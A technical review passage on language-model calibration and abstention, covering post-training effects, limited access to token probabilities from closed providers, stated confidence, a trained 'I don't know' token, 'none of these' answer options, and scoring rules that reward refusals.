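Post-training does not always make calibration worse. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) found that it raised confidence in all three model pairs tested, with little change in accuracy. But *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) found that it made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three, including Qwen2.5-7B, whose calibration error fell from 17.3 to 6.6 points. That study used an approximate measure of confidence and a different task, sorting requests by what the user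 wants. Post-training can also target calibration directly. *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) used the model's own token-level confidence as the reward and reported better calibration without a loss of accuracy.

Reasoning before the answer creates a separate problem, because once a model has written "so the answer must be B", its final answer is almost certain to be B, whether or not the reasoning was sound. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that the probabilities of final answers can be heavily saturated after long reasoning. It worked around this by interrupting the model 95 percent of the way through its reasoning, asking for a one-token answer and reading the probabilities there.

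### Can users still see the probabilities?

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all its logits. Customers of closed models see only what the provider returns, and providers now return less than they used to. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists what the main providers returned up to March 2026. OpenAI gave the probabilities of the 20 most likely tokens for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and none for GPT-5. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 it gave at most five, and only in some configurations. Google returned token probabilities for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for Gemini 3.0 Pro or 3.1 Pro. Anthropic has never returned them for any Claude model. Five tokens are enough for a question with four options but not for one with ten.

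Reasoning models don't support log probabilities, according to an error message quoted in *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user who wanted the probabilities as confidence scores for classification got them only after switching reasoning off, and lost them again when requiring a fixed output format. Customers may therefore have to give up the model's best answers to get probabilities.

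A substitute is to ask the model how confident it is. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared these stated confidences with the sample-counting version of entropy over meanings. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two had almost the same AUROC, at 78.5 and 79.0 percent. On newer models, stated confidence had the higher AUROC, at 80.9 versus 72.7 percent on Gemini 3.5 Flash and 85.1 versus 73.5 percent on Claude Sonnet 4.6, possibly because heavier post-training makes repeated samples agree even when they are wrong.

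Hsiao found a similar reversal when models had to judge the quality of summaries. On more subjective tasks, scores based on token probabilities held up better than stated confidence with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but the reverse was true with GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. But some recent models are still bad at stating their confidence. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a Brier score of 0.367, by far the worst in the study, compared with 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

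Results from open models are a poor guide to closed ones. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) ranked confidence scores by how well they detected wrong mouse clicks. The rankings had an average correlation of 0.71 between pairs of open-weight test settings, but 0.08 between open-weight and closed models. Another option is to train a separate model to judge the answers. *Pinocchio* (Hayes, Pal and colleagues, 2026) trained one on responses from seven language models and reached an AUROC of 86.2 percent on new responses from the same seven.

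### A token for "I don't know"

A language model can already write "I don't know", but predicting ordinary text does little to teach it when to do so. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added a special token with that meaning to the vocabulary and continued pretraining. The method takes its examples from the model's own mistakes and, unlike the K+1 training of image classifiers, uses no outside data.

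Whenever the model's top token is wrong, part of the training target moves from the correct token to the new one. The share that moves is

λ = ½ × (1 − probability of the correct token / largest probability)

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of" and the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.6 and "France" 0.2. Then λ is one third, so the target becomes two thirds "France" and one third "I don't know". If the model's most likely token is correct, λ is zero, and an extra penalty pushes the probability of "I don't know" down.

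The new "I don't know" token never gets more than half of any single target, but it can still become the most likely output. For example, the model's best guess might be right in 20 percent of many similar sentences, while the correct token in the rest is one of many rare names. Nearly half of the target moves to "I don't know" in that other 80 percent, which gives it close to 40 percent overall, about twice the share of the best guess. The formula moves less of the target when the model gives several tokens similar probabilities. If the top token has a probability of 0.11 and the correct one has 0.10, λ is below 0.05.

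Cohen and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on questions rewritten as sentences to complete. Precision is the percentage of attempted answers that were right, and recall is the percentage of all questions that the model answered correctly.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
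| Threshold on first token's probability | 70.4 | 41.1 | 64.6 | 20.6 |
| Agreement in meaning between samples | 68.5 | 52.5 | 68.7 | 20.4 |
| "I don't know" token | 72.5 | 52.0 | 78.1 | 20.5 |

On TriviaQA, the token cut wrong answers from 48 to about 20 per 100 questions without losing any right ones. On PopQA, it cut them from 64.5 to about 6, but the model also lost 15 of its 35.5 right answers and declined about three quarters of the questions. The loss of recall on PopQA is large, although Cohen and colleagues describe the token's effect on recall as small. The token still did better than the probability threshold, which at the same recall let through about 11 wrong answers per 100 questions, nearly twice as many. Further training on the same text without the new token brought no such gain.

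The method required a billion tokens of extra training and was fragile. Without the cap of one half and the extra penalty, the model learned to answer "I don't know" to everything. Even with these safeguards, training failed for the two smallest models, with 70 and 160 million parameters, because their initial probability for the new token was so small that it rounded to zero, which made the loss enormous.

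### "None of these" as an answer option

One can also add a refusal to the list of options in the prompt. This needs no training, since the prompt gives the extra option its meaning. "None of these" is right when the list lacks a correct answer, as with an image from outside a classifier's classes, whereas "I don't know" is right when the model is likely to be mistaken, even if the correct answer is on the list.

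Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, deleted the correct option from ten-option mathematics questions and prompted models to abstain if no listed option was valid. The table shows how often, in percent, the models picked a wrong option anyway. The last column covers only questions the model had answered correctly in every run before the deletion.

| Model | Accuracy before deletion | Wrong option chosen | Wrong option chosen, solved questions |
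|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 98.3 | 11.6 | 10.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7 | 20.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2 | 9.9 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 78.1 | 52.2 | 45.5 |

The last column is the most informative because a model that can solve a problem has enough information to recognize that the solution isn't listed. The wording of the instruction had a large effect. When the prompt mentioned only the penalty for wrong answers, Gemini 3 Flash chose a wrong option on 31.2 percent of the solved questions, rather than 9.1 percent.

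The six models tested with different penalties for wrong answers made almost the same choices whatever the penalty, which suggests that they weren't weighing their confidence against the stated scores. A larger penalty should have made them more reluctant to guess. A right answer earned 4 points, so a guess raises the expected score if its chance of being right exceeds 11 percent with a penalty of half a point, or 33 percent with a penalty of 2 points.

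A printed "none of these" option also causes false refusals, much as a garbage class does. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, removed the answers to two in every five questions about long passages. In one format, the models matched five questions to a shared list of options and could reply "none". In the other, each question had its own list with "none of these" printed on it. The printed option lowered the rate of false answers for all eleven models, from 99 to 52 percent for Qwen3-32B and from 28 to 12 percent for Gemini 3.6 Flash. But ten of the eleven declined more questions that had an answer, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's rate rose from 14 to 27 percent. The formats also differ in other ways. The models answered with little or no reasoning, so these figures probably overstate the errors of a model that reasons first.

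Adding an option such as "Unknown" can make a model refuse questions it would have answered correctly. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025), adding it to true-or-false questions lowered accuracy by 19.8 points on average, but adding it to multiple-choice questions had little effect. Training on such options helps only partly. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) reports that after fine-tuning, models answered 57.7 percent of its "none of the above" questions correctly, still well below their usual accuracy.

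### Rewarding refusals

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites an argument by Kalai and colleagues (2025) that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. Guessing therefore can't lower the score, so training for a high score teaches a model to guess rather than refuse.

Suppose instead that a right answer earns 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −c. Under Chow's rule, the model should then answer only if its chance of being right exceeds c/(1 + c), which is 50 percent for c = 1 and 90 percent for c = 9.

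A refusal learned this way would be harder to adjust after training than a garbage class. Cross-entropy gives a garbage class a graded probability, so a user can move the threshold later. Reward pushes the model towards whichever choice has the higher expected reward. If an answer has a 60 percent chance of being right and c is 1, the best policy is always to answer; at 40 percent, it is always to refuse. The probability of "I don't know" would then be close to 0 or 1 on most questions, leaving a hospital little room to set a stricter cut-off than the developer chose.
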